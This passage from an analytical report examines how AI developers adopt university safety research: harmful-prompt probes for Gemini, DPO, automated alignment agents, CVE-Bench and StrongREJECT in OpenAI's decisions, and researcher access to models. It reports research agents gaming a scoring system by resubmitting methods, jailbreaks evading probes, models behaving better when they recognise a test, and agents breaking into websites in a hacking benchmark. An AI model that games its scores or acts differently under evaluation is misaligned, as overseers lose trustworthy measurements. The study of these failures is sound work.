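| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1% | 29% | 36% | 2.4% |
| Probe DeepMind selected | 3% | 26% | 42% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6% | 14% | 21% | 2.0% |

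An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Training one on long prompts solved the problem but raised the training cost 22-fold, because the activations would not fit in the chips' memory. The DeepMind team selected a cheaper probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt doesn't dilute the score of a harmful passage. Although trained only on shorter prompts, this probe caught 97% of the long attacks.

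Taking the highest score raises the risk of false alarms on long harmless prompts, because each one has many chances to trigger an alarm. One variant caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. No company could sell a coding assistant with that many false alarms. When the team set the thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

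Combining the two kinds of monitor gave the best results. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together they made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

The selected probe still missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories, and the team acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. They present probes as one of several layers of defence.

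The paper states that its findings informed the use of probes in public versions of Gemini. This is firsthand evidence of adoption, but it doesn't specify which probe Google installed or how many attacks the probe has stopped. The general idea came from a university and Google's staff made it work at scale, a division of labour one would expect given academic incentives.

### Direct preference optimisation

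Developers often train a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. The usual method was to train a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scored highly. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

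Their argument starts from the fact that reinforcement learning has to balance two aims, a high reward and staying close to the starting model. The mathematics of that trade-off has a known best solution, in which the reward for an answer depends on how much more likely the trained model is to give it than the starting model was. The formula for the reward also contains a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is hard to calculate, but it cancels out when both answers respond to the same prompt. What remains is a quantity that ordinary training can minimise:

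loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₊/q₊) − log(p₋/q₋)])

The trained model gives the preferred answer a probability of p₊ and the rejected one p₋. The starting model gave them q₊ and q₋. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the trained model may move from the starting model.

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626 with β at 0.1. Training continues to push the two answers apart, but each further step has less effect.

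Meta described its use of DPO in its 2024 technical report on Llama 3, a family of open-weight models. It had also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and found that DPO needed less computing for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta's engineers modified DPO by leaving formatting tokens out of the loss, because these made training unstable, and by adding a term that stops the preferred answers from becoming less likely. They also included safety examples in the preference data.

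DPO went from a university paper into Meta's training in about a year, and the company's stated reasons for using it suggest that safety had little to do with the decision. DPO works for any preference that someone can express in pairs, such as shorter answers or tidier code, so developers would have wanted it even if nobody worried about dangerous models. It also removed a stage from training, so engineers could try it without adding anything to the finished product.

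Training that takes less computing power has still helped safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to make small models behave better. Of the methods they proposed for reducing power-seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly direct preference optimization (DPO). A university group with one good graphics processor can run the same kind of experiment.

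### Why developers turn methods down

Companies seldom announce that they have decided against a method. OpenAI's hesitation over its watermark is a rare public case. Most other evidence comes from what engineers say about academic work or from the problems that adopters had to fix.

Wan, Saxe and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, asked why companies rarely used academic AI models that find and repair security flaws in software. The team consisted of four people from Meta and three from universities, and they based the study on half-hour interviews with ten practitioners, along with team meetings and internal material. They identified three barriers:

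- Companies wanted a tool that was extremely good at the most serious flaws, while academics tended to offer one tool for every kind.
- Teams needed to adapt a tool to their own code and connect it to the tools they already had, which few academic models allowed.
- Academic papers said little about what a tool would cost to run or how much staff time it would save.

Poor evidence made the third barrier worse. Academics often tested their models on data in which half of the code was faulty, but most real code is sound. If half of the samples are faulty, a detector that catches 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound code is correct in nine out of ten alarms. If only 100 of 10,000 samples are faulty, the same detector finds 90 of them and raises 990 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 12 is then correct, and a security team would soon stop reading the alarms.

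Companies could not even try many of the tools. Wan and his co-authors cite a review of 55 papers on using deep learning to find flaws. Only about a quarter of the papers came with a public tool. More than half of those tools had incomplete documentation, and over a quarter did not work. It is understandable that a company would ignore a method if it had to repair the code first.

The study is a limited guide to AI safety. It covers one kind of security tool, the researchers acknowledge that their employers' priorities may have biased the results, and coding models have improved greatly since 2024. But the complaints about cost and fit closely match the problems Google DeepMind had to fix in its probes two years later. Academic probes looked accurate on short prompts, much as the academic detectors looked accurate on balanced data.

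Cost often decides whether a developer adopts a safeguard, because the safeguard usually runs on every request. A developer may be able to afford a check that adds 1% to the cost of each answer, but one that doubles the cost has to prevent something very serious. Probes and SynthID-Text both add little cost.

The delay a safety method adds can matter as much as the money it costs. If a second model has to read a prompt before the first one answers, the user waits longer, especially when the prompt includes a long document. Methods that need new infrastructure also take up time that engineers could spend on the next release.

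Besides blocking harmless requests, a safeguard can make a product less useful by worsening the model's output. Desyatirikov cites research in which watermarks reduced models' performance on later tasks and made them worse at following instructions. Google found no such problem in users' ratings during its live test, but thumbs-up ratings are a crude measure and might miss small errors in specialised work.

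Some methods work better on a laboratory model than in a product. A customer who changes the sampling settings may unintentionally weaken a watermark, and a developer that serves one model through several cloud companies has to make a safeguard work on all of them. Academics rarely have such systems to test on.

Finally, a method may not work as well as its inventors claimed. Some published defences have failed when other researchers tested them with stronger attacks.

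Academics could address several of these objections before they publish. A paper on a new classifier could report its false alarms at a realistic rate of misuse, its cost per million prompts and its results on very long inputs, and include working code. This wouldn't guarantee adoption, but it would save a developer weeks of work in deciding whether to try the method. Academics would find it harder to address the objection that a method makes a product less useful, because only the developer can see how its customers react.

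### When AI agents do the research

Developers may soon need fewer methods from outside. Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could invent training methods for ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and willingness to help with disguised harmful requests. The study is also a small collaboration between a developer and a university, since Anthropic's fellowship programme supported Chen, and Chen's colleagues included Kirchner, who works at Anthropic, and Wen, who is at Berkeley.

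For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They started from a literature survey, proposed methods, wrote the code and trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes at a time on one processor. A separate program scored their results on several safety benchmarks, and the agents shared these results on a forum. The rules excluded any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities or copied answers from a stronger model.

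The best methods improved the models on all ten problems, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly cases where agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Chen and his co-authors compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. They gave each person up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven problems, then implemented the idea themselves. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours.

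That result is less decisive than it sounds, and the researchers do not treat it as a direct comparison. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could test an idea, see its score and improve it. The winning agent method was also the best of roughly 150, so some of its lead was probably luck. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same number of attempts, and might include researchers from the leading companies, who may have more time and stronger incentives.

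Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour, and they paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. The agents' rate covers only the use of the language model, so the processors for training would cost extra.

The agents did not seem to need a human idea to start from. They did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 runs where the researchers gave them one of the human ideas. However, the agents in both sets of runs had read the same published literature, much of it by people. When the researchers removed the literature review from one run on sycophancy, the agents' score dropped from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible improvement. The size of the drop is uncertain because this was a single run, but it suggests that the agents relied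 partly on earlier human research.

In the most ambitious test, which came closer to a product, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning solution used only about 2,400 examples. But the audit covered no other problems, and Sonnet had been optimising for it. The researchers do not report that Anthropic used the result in a model it sold.

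In Google DeepMind's work on probes, an automated search produced a design that performed about as well as the best one the company's researchers had invented.

If these results hold up, developers will have less use for a common kind of university paper, one that offers a new training recipe for a problem that already has good benchmarks. Agents could produce dozens of such recipes in a weekend, on the developer's own models. They could also make it much cheaper to test the recipes that academics publish. More university methods might then reach products, but academics might get less credit for them, because an agent may combine five papers into a method that resembles none of them.

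The main experiments used small public models and short training runs, and the code is public, so a university group could also run its own agents. A developer's larger advantage is that it can repeat the experiments on models that outsiders never see.

Agents help much less when it is hard to tell whether an answer is right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on such questions could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer might then be wrongly confident that a model is safe, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to this kind of work, and that agents cannot optimise against a problem nobody can yet measure.

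Developers should want more university research that discovers new failures, builds ways to measure them and checks whether the results of automated safety research are real. But they may not pay for it, because an outside group that finds errors in a company's automated safety research may delay a release, whereas a cheaper training method is obviously useful to the company.

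## How developers use safety tests built at universities

Tests are the easiest kind of university safety research to trace to a company's use, because developers publish the scores in their system cards. Between December 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI used a hacking test from the University of Illinois to help judge how dangerous its new models were. Many other academic tests seem to have had much less effect, and the researchers who built them often do not know whether any company has run them.

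### How a university builds a test

The Illinois test is called CVE-Bench, after a public catalogue of known software flaws (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). It measures whether an AI agent can break into websites. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, describe how they made it:

1. **Define the harm.** They chose eight kinds of successful attack, such as making a site unreachable, changing its database or logging in as its administrator.
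2. **Choose the tasks.** They went through flaws published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept those in free, open-source web applications that they could reproduce. This left 40, all with a severity rating of critical.
3. **Build the tasks.** For each flaw they set up a working copy of the vulnerable site and broke into it themselves, to prove that it was possible. Each took 5 to 24 hours of work, or 200 to 960 hours for the whole set.
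4. **Write the grader.** After the agent's attack, a program checks whether any of the eight things happened, for instance whether a forbidden file now exists.
5. **Publish.** They put the code and data online, where any developer can use them. A run with their agents cost less than $100.

One task involves a WordPress plug-in for online courses that did not check users' permissions, so a stranger could delete data. In the harder "zero-day" version of the test, the agent gets only the site's address and the list of goals. In the easier "one-day" version, it also gets a short public description of the flaw.

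One of the agents did better without the flaw descriptions. It had found a weak login form that was easier to attack than the described flaw, and the grader accepts any successful break-in. CVE-Bench therefore measures whether an agent can break into a site, which is what the site's owner would care about, but not whether it can find a particular flaw.

A program can detect some harms, for instance by checking whether a file exists, but others are a matter of judgement. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed a researcher who had built a mental-health test. He needed several training sessions and rounds of labelling because even clinical psychiatrists disagreed about what counted as harm.

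### Publicity, comparison and decisions

A developer can use a test score to advertise a model, compare it with other models, or decide whether and how to release it. The same score can serve all three purposes, so its appearance in a system card does not show how the developer used it.

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) asked 19 people in the United States how they used benchmarks. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. All three groups used benchmarks to compare models, but only the researchers tended to treat a better score as sufficient proof of a better model. The product and policy groups needed to know whether a model was good enough for real users, which they could not learn from a ranking. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not much help in judging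 which of two people is healthier.

Bad scores had more influence than good ones. A research engineer said a very poor result could be a "hammer blow" to a project, while a good one rarely settled whether to release a model. However, a software developer in the study had never seen anyone launch a model, or hold one back, because of a benchmark.

### CVE-Bench in OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, requires extra safeguards for models with "High" ability in cybersecurity. A model is High if it could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by attacking reasonably well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI tests for three skills. It uses hacking-competition puzzles to test whether a model can find and exploit flaws, CVE-Bench to test whether it can do so consistently, and its own simulated networks to test whether it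 can carry out attacks with many steps. A model must excel at all three before OpenAI will consider it High, but excelling does not prove that it is.

| Date | Model | Result on CVE-Bench | OpenAI's decision on cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Strong, but short of the threshold | Not High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 90% | Treated as High |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Above GPT-5.2 Thinking, below GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High |

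OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) explained that a pattern of even occasional mistakes would rule out the kind of large-scale operation the company was worried about. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) treated the model as High because it had passed the warning threshold on every test, so OpenAI could not rule out that it had the dangerous abilities. This is strong evidence that a university test contributed to a developer's decision about safeguards.

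It is harder to say how much difference the test made, because CVE-Bench was one of three tests and the other two might have led to the same decisions. OpenAI also said, in a post on cyber resilience published by December, that it was already planning as though each new model could reach High. The scores may therefore have affected when OpenAI applied its safeguards more than whether it developed them.

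OpenAI also changed the test's purpose. Zhu and his co-authors wanted to know whether agents could exploit critical flaws at all, and reported how often an agent succeeded at least once in five attempts. OpenAI's security experts thought the flaws were fairly simple, so the company measured how reliably a model exploited them, averaging the success rate of single attempts over three runs. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would score 50% by OpenAI's method but about 97% if given five attempts at each task.

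The company ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had technical trouble with the rest. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, but its score would have been about 77% if it had failed all six missing tasks and about 92% if it had solved them all. With 34 tasks, each is worth almost three percentage points, so a small gap between two models means little.

OpenAI used version 1.0 in all three cards. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of hacking agents, used version 2.1 because an audit had found problems with how the original measured success. Keeping version 1.0 lets OpenAI compare new models with earlier ones, but leaves those problems in place. Running both versions on one model would show how much those problems affect the results.

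### Who paid for CVE-Bench

The AI Safety Fund, to which OpenAI contributes, gave the University of Illinois a grant for a project called "Cybersecurity Risk Evaluations of AI Agents with Computer Interaction Capabilities", according to the Frontier Model Forum. CVE-Bench came from the same university and fits that description. If the grant had paid for CVE-Bench, OpenAI would have helped to fund a university test that it used in its own decisions.

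Neither the Forum's announcement nor the paper on the test links the grant to the test. The announcement does not name the professor in charge or anything the project produced. In the paper, Zhu and his co-authors thank Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences for funding, the research facility CloudLab for computing, and the US AI Safety Institute for help with developing the test, but they do not mention the AI Safety Fund.

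The dates also make the link unlikely. The AI Safety Fund did not publish its call for cybersecurity proposals until November 2024, and CVE-Bench came out only four months later. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had already awarded $800,000 for hacking benchmarks in January 2024 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, according to its grant record *University of Illinois Foundation*. Daniel Kang, the last-named author on the CVE-Bench paper, led that project. A second Good Ventures record, *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*, shows another $265,000 in April 2025.

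Schmidt Sciences has its own $10 million safety programme, which supports Kang's work on AI agents and cyberattacks, according to Adams in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*. Schmidt Sciences also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, so its money could in principle have reached the project through the fund. But the fund's grant may have paid for later work by Kang's group or for a different group at Illinois.

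OpenAI was using CVE-Bench, a university test funded by philanthropists, within nine months of its publication, which is fast for university research. There is no sign that OpenAI had to fund the work first. A harder successor, CVE-Bench++, has funding from Capital One, an American bank. Banks have an interest in knowing how well AI agents can attack websites, so they may be a useful source of funding for tests that developers do not pay for.

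### StrongREJECT, a test OpenAI replaced

OpenAI treated StrongREJECT, another academic test, differently. Published in 2024 by a group that included Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley, StrongREJECT measures how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick the model into answering requests it should refuse. OpenAI cites the paper in its December card but does not mention who funded it.

OpenAI adapted a university safety test. It inserted known jailbreaks into examples from its existing tests of forbidden content and had its own graders judge the answers. Because OpenAI supplied much of the content, its scores are not comparable with those in academic papers.

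GPT-5.2-Codex gave safe answers 93.3% of the time on this test, down from 96.7% for the previous model, so the share of unsafe answers doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. OpenAI called the result acceptable because it did not expect people to use a coding model for general conversation. OpenAI may well be right, but the case shows that a developer can release a model even after it scores worse than its predecessor on an academic safety test.

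Before launching GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, OpenAI replaced its version of StrongREJECT with a harder test based on its own red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The simulated attacker in the new test can change tactics over several turns of a conversation. This was a sensible improvement, but it was also another case of a company replacing a university's test with its own.

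By the time it assessed GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI relied on few university tests for its most serious decisions. Under its Preparedness Framework, it ran ten tests it had chosen, covering biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Only CVE-Bench clearly came from a university. The others came from OpenAI, the non-profits SecureBio and FutureHouse, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and public hacking competitions.

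### Authors who hear nothing back

Li and her co-authors interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, each for about an hour, between November 2025 and January 2026. Several did not know whether anyone used their work. One had put a benchmark online, presented it at a conference and talked to people about it, but said, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used".

The same person had planned to keep improving the test but lost the incentive after getting no feedback. Only one of the five authors regularly updated a benchmark, and the other four had no plans to do so. The academic who worked on mental health said that to update his he would need new data, which was hard to get.

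The participants who worked in industry said their companies did not use published benchmarks to judge the safety of their products. The companies used red-teaming, records of what users had typed, and users' feedback, and kept changing these internal tests as the products changed. Some of the five also doubted that benchmarks meant much. One thought companies often published them as part of a public-relations campaign, and another worried that benchmarks gave developers a false sense of safety.

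Five people are far too few to show how common any of this is. Even if all five had agreed on a point and had been a random sample, the true share of benchmark authors who agreed could be as low as about 55%. Li and her co-authors found them through their own contacts and social media, so the sample was not random. Four of the five worked in industry at the time, leaving only one current academic. Their subjects included bias, toxicity and mental health, but not cybersecurity. The paper does not identify their employers, which may not include any of the largest AI developers.

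Other evidence suggests that many academic tests are not maintained. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018. It classes the code of 137 of them, about 70%, as stale and puts only seven in its "Popular" category. A test with stale code may still be in use, since a finished test may need no changes, but developers are less likely to trust a test that nobody maintains.

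Daniel Kang is an exception. His profile at MATS, a research training programme, states that frontier laboratories and governments use CVE-Bench, but does not name them. He could have learned of OpenAI's use from its system cards, which cite the CVE-Bench paper. When a company runs a test without publishing the score, the test's author has no such source.

Developers could, with very little effort, tell authors that they had tried a test, which version they used and why they stopped, but a company might not want to reveal which tests its models do badly on. Li and her co-authors suggest that a third party such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, could collect this feedback and pass it on. That could work well if the agency combined reports from several developers, so that no author could tell which company had made a particular complaint.

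### Why the interviews and the system cards differ

OpenAI used CVE-Bench, although industry participants said they did not rely on published tests. Both can be true, partly because a developer can report a score that has little influence on its decisions. For example, OpenAI included StrongREJECT in its December card, but it explained away the worse result and soon replaced the test.

Whether developers use a university's test also depends on its subject. Security experts can agree that an agent has broken into a website, but developers have their own rules about what a model should say. One participant in Hardy's study, who built safety benchmarks at a company, said that public ones were unsuitable because the company's policy was specific to it. A company can use its own test instead, as OpenAI does for bias. OpenAI gives the model the same request from users with typically male and female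 names, such as Brian and Ashley, and has another model grade the answers for harmful stereotypes. It chose prompts that it considered about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, then divided the result by ten to estimate bias in ordinary use.

Companies also have data that universities lack. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write its own version of the last answer. It used these answers to estimate how often the new model would break each rule in ordinary use. A university could publish this method but could not run it without the conversations, so even a well-designed academic test of everyday behaviour would be at a disadvantage.

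A university test is most likely to affect a developer's decision when its result is easy to verify, the danger does not depend on one company's rules, and the developer has already said what it will do if the score is too high. CVE-Bench met all three conditions, but most tests of bias or emotional harm meet none of them, so a company can more easily replace them with its own.

### What the scores measure

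Developers also have good reasons to doubt academic safety tests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found the same weaknesses again and again:

- **Coverage.** 170 tested only for known problems with prompts fixed in advance, while just two looked for entirely unforeseen ones.
- **Severity.** 166 relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harms, and only 14 of those justified how they did it.
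- **Realism.** 143 used a single exchange with the model, although people often have long conversations with chatbots.

The counts come from classifying the tests by hand and are approximate, but the pattern is clear enough. OpenAI's new jailbreak test addresses the weakness in realism by using conversations with several turns.

Even an accurate score may say little about how much harm a model will do, because some dangerous requests are much more common than others. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests:

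expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of sexual ones in an academic test. In a large collection of real conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% and sexual ones 5.93%. The paper's formula multiplies these shares by the model's failure rates, which gives about 11 answered self-harm requests and 9,000 answered sexual requests per million conversations. (The paper's table implies only about 1,200 for sexual requests, which does not match its formula.) The failure rate for sexual requests is about seven times higher, but the model would answer them about 800 times as often because they are much more common. A developer would still have to judge severity, since one dangerous answer about self-harm could matter more than thousands of sexual ones.

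This kind of adjustment can mislead if a developer uses it to compare models. In a trial test on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in scenarios about suicide attempts was about 14 times that from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Both models gave inadequate replies at the same rate, 12.5%. The estimates differed because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of the users and Claude 3%. The estimates could help a regulator decide where to look first, but they do not show that one model is safer to talk to.

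Li and her co-authors cite an older paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024), which argues that some safety scores mostly track general capability. A more capable model gets more facts right, so it may do better on a test of truthfulness even if its developer has done no safety work. The developer can then present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. One way to check a safety test is to compare many models' scores on it with their general capability. If the two rise together almost perfectly, the safety test adds little information.

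The criticism does not apply to tests like CVE-Bench, which is supposed to track capability. It measures a model's ability to attack websites, so a higher score means a more dangerous model. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that GPT-5 could count as less safe than the much weaker GPT-2, which could never have helped anyone design a weapon.

OpenAI's results also include safety scores that did not rise with capability. GPT-5.2-Codex had stronger hacking skills than its predecessor but did worse on the version of StrongREJECT that OpenAI ran. GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, slightly below GPT-5.2's 63.3%. Two comparisons cannot show whether safety scores generally rise with capability. A test whose scores do rise with capability can still be worth running, because people are better off with truthful answers whatever made the model truthful, but a developer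 should not claim credit for safety work based on that test alone.

### When a test wears out

In March 2025, the best agent solved 8% of CVE-Bench's tasks on a single attempt without a description of the flaw, according to *CyberEvolver*. By February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. The two results come from different set-ups, but the test clearly went from very hard to nearly too easy in 11 months. Developers can still use it to detect that a model has become dangerous, but not to distinguish well between the strongest models.

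OpenAI has since cited other evidence of its models' hacking abilities. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had earned a perfect score on a test called ExploitBench and found two previously unknown flaws on its own. The perfect score means that ExploitBench is also already too easy. The flaws are better evidence because no fixed list of tasks limits how many a model can find.

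A public test can also leak into training data. The flaws in CVE-Bench have been public since 2024 and the tasks since March 2025, so a later model may have been trained on them. Withholding a flaw's description from the prompt does not help if the model has memorized it. One of Li's interviewees thought a test question was valid only until someone shared it, and gave each dataset he published an estimated expiry date.

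A test kept inside a company can still overlap with the model's training data. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, used parts of the same data as its training, so they could not show how the model would handle new attacks. By contrast, OpenAI describes its biology questions from Gryphon Scientific as uncontaminated because nobody has published them.

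Commercial evaluators offer another way to keep models from relying on memorised answers. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, says in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that its new test, FrontierCyber, uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. A model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has found yet. Tests like this need a lot of expert work, and outsiders cannot easily repeat them, whereas anyone can check how CVE-Bench works.

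A university group could get some of both advantages by publishing its method and a few sample tasks, keeping the rest private and replacing them regularly. New software flaws appear all the time, so the group would not run out of tasks. The Illinois group took 5 to 24 hours per task, and at that rate one person would need between five weeks and six months to replace all 40. A developer that relies on such a test should help pay for this work, because it would lose a useful warning if the academics stopped.

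## What access to models and to developers' staff changes

A university group needs no special access to a model to run CVE-Bench, since it can pay for the queries. It needs more access to study other safety questions, such as whether a model hides its intentions or whether a safeguard survives further training. A group's access limits which questions it can study and affects how easily a developer can use the answers.

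### Seven levels of access

| Level | Research it makes possible | Why a developer may find the result easy to use | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Trying what an ordinary user might type | It concerns what customers actually see | The company may have changed the product since |
| Programming interface with credits | Running thousands of prompts automatically, as most benchmarks do | Staff can run the same code on the next model | The answers show that a model failed but not why |
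| Permission to fine-tune | Training the model further to see whether its safeguards hold | A customer could do the same damage | The company may reject the training data the study needs |
| Open weights | Reading and changing the model's internals | Staff can repeat every step | The finding may not hold for the company's own model |
| Unreleased models | Finding problems before release | There is still time to fix them | The model may change again before release |
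| Internal signals and data | Comparing a model's behaviour with its training data, private reasoning and monitoring records | The finding concerns the company's own systems | Other developers may never see the evidence |
| Work beside staff | Learning what the company has already tried and why it failed | A colleague can test an idea at once | The contact may end when one person leaves |

The levels of access cannot be strictly ranked. A group with an open-weight model can see far more of the model's workings than a customer of a closed model can, but the group is studying a different model. Researchers needed only the ability to train a model further to find emergent misalignment, but they would need a company's records to study how well its monitors perform.

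Results from research done with lower levels of access spread more easily between developers. Any developer can run a benchmark that works through an ordinary programming interface, but an outsider's discovery of a flaw in one company's training data may help only that company. Working inside a company helps more with adapting a method to that company's product, as Google DeepMind's staff did with probes for Gemini.

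Access to unreleased models mainly lets outside researchers test them earlier. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved during development) as well as the final candidates. The assessors it named, none of them a university, were the American and British AI safety institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

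### Credits, seats and the authorization gap

Academics can apply for free or cheaper use of closed models, usually as credits or seats (accounts for team members). In *After the Award* (2026), Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, examined how the public terms of such programmes cover the steps after an award. She found 15 routes to access and captured their web pages on 19 September 2026. Of the ten that met her criteria, Anthropic ran four, OpenAI ran two, and universities, a consortium and an American public agency ran the rest.

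Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements, but she found only three across the ten programmes. Nine stated who could apply. They were much less clear about what came next:

- Six did not state how long the access would last.
- Seven gave no measure of use or outcome. Some counted awards, but an award does not show that anyone used the model.
- Between five and seven did not state who was responsible for how the team used it.
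- Eight or nine did not make clear whether a researcher could start the planned work without further action by the university.

Lavinda uses the term "authorization gap" for the distance between winning access and getting the university's permission to use it as intended. This transaction-related barrier does not appear in award counts, because the developer records an award and the university records a request while the researcher waits for permission.

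Her example is her own award, a workspace with 25 seats. She wanted students to use it under supervision, with only public or unrestricted scientific information. Her university's policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even a free AI product. She did, and received an automatic ticket but no substantive answer in the next 18 days. The university had still not replied when she published. Eighteen days is about a third of the time a leading AI model has recently kept its lead, so a safety group in her position could lose much of its chance to test the newest one.

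One case shows that the gap can occur but not how often. Lavinda chose the case, took part in it and supplied the start date herself, since her screenshots do not show it. She also relied on an AI model to help classify the programmes in two separate passes. The passes agreed completely on how long access lasted, but on whether researchers could start work directly they agreed for only five of the ten programmes. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.28 for that item. Most of the eight or nine problem cases were only "possible" or "unclear", so the count is better evidence that web pages were vague than that researchers were blocked. The only definite case, in one of the two passes, was Anthropic's team plan for scientists, and Lavinda's own award appears to have been a plan of that kind.

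Her finding on outcomes is stronger, especially for developers. Three programmes had some measure of use or outcome. Only one of these, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, was run by a developer, and it cited general figures on how scientists use ChatGPT. None of the six developer programmes published a measure of what its own recipients did, though developers may keep private records.

Lavinda suggests that programmes report how many awards lead to any use, how long the first use takes and whether the work is still going after, say, 90 days. These figures would be easy to collect. To learn about adoption, a developer would also have to record whether any of its staff read or tried the results.

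### Why querying a model may not be enough

Credits mostly let researchers send a model questions and read its answers. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this access is too limited for a serious assessment. If an auditor sends 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 300 dangerous answers per million prompts. Attackers may get dangerous answers more often, because they don't choose their prompts at random.

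Casper and his co-authors wanted auditors to have two further kinds of access:

- **Access to the model's internals.** An auditor could use them to search for harmful prompts more efficiently, look for signs of a hidden ability or train the model further to bring that ability out.
- **Information about how the company made and uses the model.** Training data, code and internal test results would show an auditor where to look.

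Casper later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on assessing companies' safety and security practices as well as their models.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the non-profit evaluator Apollo Research complained that outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, a company may have been using the model internally for months. The danger also depends on the company's own monitoring, which outsiders cannot judge from a model's answers, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo's main example was from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face well before any final test. The timing problem is real, though Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator when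 it wrote this.

Access has improved since 2024, mostly for a few specialist evaluators. By November 2026, OpenAI was offering them model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The developer programmes in Lavinda's sample gave academics credits, seats or, in the life sciences, specialised access for verified users. Academics who want to study a model's internals still usually have to use an open-weight model.

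### How much safety research needs the newest models

That may matter less than Casper suggests. Researchers have produced many important results with open or older models, and the early university work on probes and direct preference optimisation did not require access to the internals of a leading developer's newest model.

A 2026 analysis tried to measure how common this is. It took 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, which its author drew from annual reviews of the field, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge how much each central result depended on frontier models. The model gave 477 of them a score:

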